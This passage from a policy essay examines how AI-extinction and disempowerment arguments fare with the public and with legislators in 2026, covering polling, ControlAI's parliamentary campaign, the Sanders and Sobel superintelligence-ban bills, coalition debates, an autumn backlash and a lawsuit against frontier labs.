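The winning themes are also less closely connected to superintelligence. Someone who signs a petition about chatbots and children has not asked for a ban on superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over such harms will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which governments could later extend to catastrophic risks. They admit that the effort might stop at age limits for chatbots. Even if their plan fully succeeded, it would produce regulation, which is less than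 FLI or Yudkowsky and Soares are asking for.

### Opinion after September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the month warnings of extinction became front-page news. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and more than half of those were "very" concerned.

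We can't tell whether the resignation raised this figure, because there is no comparable earlier one. In an earlier YouGov survey, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, only 41% were concerned about technology ending the human race. However, YouGov asked whether a technology "will cause" the end of humanity, while Quinnipiac asked whether AI could "potentially threaten" it, and a person can easily worry about the second and not the first. Quinnipiac did repeat one broader question from March, and the answers had hardly changed, with 53% now expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

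Fear for jobs was growing well before Coxon resigned. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March 2026 that 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows the clearest trend over time. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% three years later, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. A comparison across three years can't isolate the effect of one resignation. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising* (2026), a poll from 18 to 21 September, found a similar gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

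Politicizing AI could make a broad movement harder to build. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and counted their signatures on real petitions. People knew little about AI and were widely pessimistic about it, and the paper's subtitle gives its conclusion that "politicizing AI reduces mobilization potential". In 2023 the extinction argument alarmed conservatives at least as much as liberals, but it may lose that advantage if it comes to sound like a liberal cause.

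Two other concerns, human control of AI and protection of workers, have kept support in both parties. In an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and slightly fewer than half about competing with China. Human control is the central demand of the disempowerment argument, but people who fear extinction want it just as much, so the poll doesn't support one argument over the other.

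Quinnipiac came closer to making people choose. It asked Americans which worried them more, and 52% said people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said autonomous AI agents. Even at the end of that September, the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe came second. The 52% can't be counted as support for the disempowerment argument, because harm by people also includes terrorism, fraud and attempts to use AI to kill everyone. The result is still encouraging for campaigners who warn about a few people using AI to dominate everyone else, particularly since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

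Support for a ban depends heavily on the options that pollsters offer. In FLI's poll of October 2025, 64% of 2,000 American adults said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. A year later Quinnipiac included slowing down as an option, which 47% chose, while only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it, although most worried that AI models acting on their own would harm people.

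The drop from 64% to 30% doesn't mean that support halved, because FLI asked about superhuman AI, which doesn't exist yet, while Quinnipiac asked about powerful systems, which many people may take to include products they use. FLI's result suggests that a majority was open to a conditional prohibition before extinction became front-page news.

None of these polls can show which argument produced the opinions they record, or what the same people would have said if the news in September had been about lost jobs or concentrated power.

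### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think the extinction argument would do damage even if it persuaded everyone. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other AI ethics scholars made this case in March 2023, in response to FLI's call for a pause. They argued that speculation about powerful future minds draws attention away from what companies are doing now, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They said such speculation also advertises the companies' products by making them sound impressive, and shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines.

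Other critics suspect that large companies welcome the subject because it keeps the discussion among executives and technical experts, or because it could lead to licences that smaller rivals can't afford.

These objections apply mainly to the extinction argument. The scholars themselves list concentrated power as a present harm, and a disempowerment campaign aimed at the companies could include most of the other harms on their list.

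Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, two political scientists, tested whether warnings about catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. In experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more to begin with. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, written by a founder, argues against leading with extinction but still accepts this finding as good news.

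Other evidence supports this. Clearer Thinking asked Americans in October 2025 about 16 concerns, from job losses to plagiarism, and found one dominant factor behind the answers, meaning that people who worried a lot about one problem tended to worry about the others too. After several weeks of headlines about rogue AI, respondents to the Associated Press-NORC poll still cared as much about protecting workers as about human control.

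Scott Alexander answers the charge that the warnings are marketing by pointing to the 2024 survey of AI researchers. A marketing plan by a few chief executives would not explain why so many researchers take the danger seriously.

The critics have a point about 2023, when the heads of the leading companies signed a warning that required nothing of them. But the same people did not join the 2025 call for a ban, so a campaign that uses extinction to argue for a ban hardly serves their interests. Ortutay and Sanders report that by the autumn of 2026 some company leaders were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. A critic could see that as an attempt to protect their position, but a claim can be true even if a company profits from it.

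Hoes and Gilardi's result is convincing within its limits, but a few headlines in an experiment are much weaker than months of coverage, and the experiments measured concern rather than action. They also left out editors and legislators, for whom distraction is most likely to be a problem. A member of the public can worry about extinction without worrying less about biased welfare decisions, but a newspaper has only one front page, and a legislative committee may hold only a few hearings on AI in a year. If the committee devotes those hearings to rogue machines, people whom an algorithm has wrongly denied benefits may have to wait, however many voters sympathise with them.

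## How the choice of argument shapes campaigns and coalitions

The extinction argument does badly with the general public, but a ban also depends on legislators, and some campaigners think legislators are the people who most need to hear it.

### Leading with extinction

MIRI (2024), the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and explained in its communications strategy why it prefers to be blunt. Politicians usually pass laws by compromising, and MIRI expects compromise to make a ban useless. It thinks politicians will hold out for a strong enough law only if they understand that the alternative would kill everyone, "including their children". A milder message might win more votes, but the people it won over would have no reason to refuse a bad compromise.

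MIRI also saw a gap to fill because, it said, many people at more diplomatic organisations agreed with it in private but offered a "watered-down version" in public. MIRI put no effort into protests or grassroots campaigning in 2024.

Since then MIRI has sought a wider audience for the same message. On its *Take Action* page, it advises supporters that a large coalition is likely to be more useful than "a small but passionate one". *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, September 2026) presented the extinction argument to readers of Zeteo, a progressive outlet, which paired the essay with one by a sceptic.

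The campaign group ControlAI has tested direct warnings about extinction on legislators. *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes the method Gabriel Alfour devised for the group. ControlAI gets people's attention through public advertisements and cold emails to politicians, tells them about superintelligence and extinction, and asks them to act publicly. It spends almost no effort on persuasion, because Alfour finds that people who hear about the danger already want to stay alive. Experts had warned him that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction. By February 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had backed its campaign.

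By 5 May, 125 UK lawmakers supported ControlAI's campaign, according to lgonza and a co-author in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the rest in devolved legislatures. By August, ControlAI also listed more than 30 Canadian supporters on its *Superintelligent AI* page and reported there that it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries.

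This is fast work for about three staff. The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, including Zero Hour, which took five and a half years to win the support of 246 MPs and peers for a climate bill. That is about 45 a year, against about 70 a year for ControlAI at Westminster. The assessors disclose that their group collaborates with ControlAI. They compared campaigns rather than messages, so the same staff might have collected as many names for a statement about jobs or children. The result does show that talk of extinction doesn't put off every politician, as Alfour's advisers had feared it would.

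The wording of ControlAI's statement makes the result harder to interpret. It mentions the risk of extinction only by reporting that scientists and chief executives have called reducing it a global priority. It asserts that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems rather than a ban. An MP could sign it purely out of concern for security.

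One commenter on Alfour's post counted only 35 of the 650 MPs in the Commons among the 112 supporters. The commenter looked up five of them and found that only Ben Lake, a Welsh nationalist, had spoken about superintelligence. Another commenter distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies making a lot of money.

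Some supporters have since done more than sign. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Lake went on to seek limits on superintelligence and an international agreement (Mansfield, October 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). These actions are better evidence for ControlAI's method than the 125 signatures, because they concern a ban. However, the government declined to support Sobel's bill, and backbench bills rarely become law.

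ControlAI drafted the bill, but the bill rests more on loss of control than on extinction. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it covers AI that could seriously damage British security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" human authorities. Sobel told the Commons that "we need to take back control", the slogan of the Brexit campaign. Browne (2026), a former defence secretary who supports ControlAI, warned in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that superintelligence would "strip all states of their sovereignty" and possibly extinguish humanity. Extinction may get a politician's attention, but the disempowerment argument is easier to write into law because a government already has a duty to protect its own authority.

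Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, urged governments in TIME in September 2026 to ban superintelligence "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). A smaller disaster might make the public easier to convince, but a campaign that relies on one assumes that it will come before a larger one and stay small.

PauseAI, which campaigns in several countries to halt the most advanced AI, relies more on volunteers and protests. An organiser of its American branch told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the branch accepts people with any worry about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. Its protests have still been small. Holly Elmore, who runs the branch, has said that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

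Elmore also spoke at Stop the AI Race, a protest in San Francisco in March 2026, as did Soares. It drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The extinction argument may not be the only reason for the low turnout. The protesters wanted chief executives to promise to pause if everyone else did too, and a demand with that condition is hard to express in a slogan.

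### Populists on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026. On 3 September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. His argument was about control. In an interview for Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), he asked, "Do we really want to develop a super intelligence" that could "act independently of human control?"

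*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, counts AI as superintelligence if it meets either of two definitions. The first covers AI able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the American government. The second covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This second definition is much broader than FLI's "essentially all cognitive tasks", and a regulator could plausibly apply it to products already on sale. Dean Ball's worry about definitions therefore applies more to this bill than to FLI's statement.

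Sanders also goes further than MIRI, which says that never building such systems would be tragic and that it wants humanity to build them once people know how to do so safely.

Some people who fear catastrophe have endorsed the bill despite this difference. A software engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, did so because he thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

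On the right, Steve Bannon talks about superintelligence in terms of the species. He told Blaze Media that AI was "the most important thing that's happening in the history of the homo sapiens". He signed FLI's call for a ban, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in May that he and more than 60 other Trump allies also wanted the government to vet powerful AI before release, and that he had warned about lost jobs for over a year. Vetting would still allow a superintelligence that passed. Sanders's separate proposal for a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on AI companies' stock, would not prevent superintelligence either, but would share its profits.

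Opposition to layoffs or data centres is therefore a poor guide to support for a ban, and the November 2026 midterm elections mostly tested that kind of opposition. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, found that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

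Transformer also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups in favour of AI safety did well. This is encouraging for supporters of regulation, but some of the candidates the safety groups backed would have won anyway in a Democratic landslide. Since superintelligence was not among the main AI issues, the results provide little evidence about whether voters would respond better to arguments about extinction or about disempowerment.

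### The argument over a big tent

Members of a big-tent coalition like FLI's need to share only the demand. Alex McCoy, who organises the left for the advocacy group Humans First, argues in Transformer's April article that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence by persuasion alone. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political funds, had by then reported raising more than $75 million. McCoy wants alliances with people already affected by AI because he expects them to fight hardest. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination", by appealing to parents' worries about their children and neighbours' worries about data centres.

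Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, expects a movement that takes up everyone's concerns to end up dropping extinction, since the measures that rally a crowd don't necessarily make good policy. Legislators could satisfy most of the coalition with rules on child safety or protection for workers and leave superintelligence legal. Leicht also fears that a badly run popular movement would waste the field's best assets, which are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation.

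McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that show up will decide what the law contains. This is a good reason to join a coalition, but it doesn't guarantee that the coalition will insist on a ban. PauseAI's American branch has a better safeguard: it accepts any reason for joining but only one set of demands. Cathy Rogers of the Social Change Lab thinks the climate movement holds together in much the same way, because its factions agree on the goal of limiting warming. She wonders whether the groups worried about AI could ever agree on a goal.

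Some people in AI safety also worry about "conflationary alliances", whose members rally around a word but mean different things by it. "Superintelligence" is an obvious candidate for such a word, since Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed FLI's call for a ban while using the word to mean manipulative chatbots. Such an alliance can last until somebody has to define the word in a law. Politicians may also need an accurate picture of the danger before they pass measures as drastic as those MIRI wants, such as a treaty and strict limits on who may own AI chips.

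A coalition can reduce this problem by defining its demand early, as Sanders and Casar did. But their bill had little chance of passing Congress in 2026, so its supporters have not yet had to choose between the ban and something easier to pass.

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* warns of another danger, that the issue will become partisan. It compares AI safety advocates to an astronomer who discovers an asteroid heading for Earth, appeals to Congress, and then keeps tweeting about zoning reform, which leads people to doubt the asteroid. The essay argues that the fossil fuel industry managed to brand the climate movement as left-wing despite its universal message, partly because activists kept taking positions on unrelated subjects. It recommends that safety organisations stay nonpartisan and cultivate allies in both parties, and that their public figures keep quiet about other causes.

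This argument is against opinions on housing, immigration or the Middle East. It does not apply to the disempowerment case, because the essay counts preventing humanity's full disempowerment among the movement's central aims. Jobs and children's safety are harder to classify, since they concern AI but not superintelligence in particular.

One reader replied that avoiding the left had already done harm, because people worried about AI went to work for the companies and would have been warier of the commercial motive if they had belonged to a left-wing movement. Another pointed out that about half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, favour action on climate change, so a cause with a left-wing reputation can still have supporters on the right. The essay's author answered that AI safety would need Republicans, who would hold power until at least 2028. Democrats have since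 won Congress, but a ban would still need President Trump's signature. Sanders and Bannon attended the same conference on AI in September, and an alliance that includes both is probably better protection than one that includes only scientists.

The remaining objection is about honesty. Alfour thinks it is wrong for people who believe in extinction risk to campaign on AI without making that belief clear. His own organisation, ControlAI, has faced the same charge from Oliver Habryka, who commented on Alfour's post that it had campaigned against deepfakes mainly to slow AI down and had exaggerated the harm they do. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading, though he had already described it as one of several short campaigns that ControlAI ran before it could raise money to focus on superintelligence.

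Sherman avoids most of this problem by telling people that extinction is his main concern while he helps them with theirs. Campaigners in a broad coalition don't have to hide their concern about extinction, but they may be tempted to, because it is the least popular part of their message.

One risk of the extinction argument is that somebody may think it justifies violence. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. The man had reportedly written about existential risk from AI and posted in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack. An article in Transformer argues that political organising gives frightened people an alternative to violence, and that decades of dire warnings about the climate have not led to the violence one might expect. Many of the people who cheered the attack online had no connection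 to AI safety, so anger at billionaires, which a populist campaign would encourage, carries a similar risk.

### The autumn backlash and a lawsuit

Jacob Coxon's resignation thread of 8 September 2026 drew 173 million views. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI's salience rose more in a week than in the previous year. This complicates the finding that talk of extinction leaves people's priorities unchanged. But Coxon had worked at Anthropic, and weeks of news coverage followed, so the messenger and the publicity may have mattered more than the argument.

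Critics of AI safety responded within days. Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funded much early AI safety work, is a "doomer cult" and that AI safety belongs to the "woke left". Many of the posts came from accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political funds or the White House. Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Johnston picked accounts that were already promoting these attacks, so his analysis can't show how much of the criticism was coordinated. He also found some critics with no known ties to the industry.

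The attacks focused on who the advocates were and who funded them. Leading with extinction did not keep the movement from becoming partisan, even though everyone has an interest in staying alive. A broader coalition might have weakened the charge that the movement was a small, rich sect, but if most of the new members came from the left, it might also have lent support to the charge that the movement was left-wing.

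On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

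The suit combines the extinction argument with a more ordinary complaint, that companies shouldn't profit by exposing the public to a danger they admit. A consumer group can make that complaint without sharing MIRI's certainty. The companies can hardly call the danger imaginary without contradicting their own chief executives. But they could still argue that a warning about future systems doesn't make it unfair to develop the present ones, and a judge may be reluctant to use consumer law to settle whether anyone should build superintelligence.
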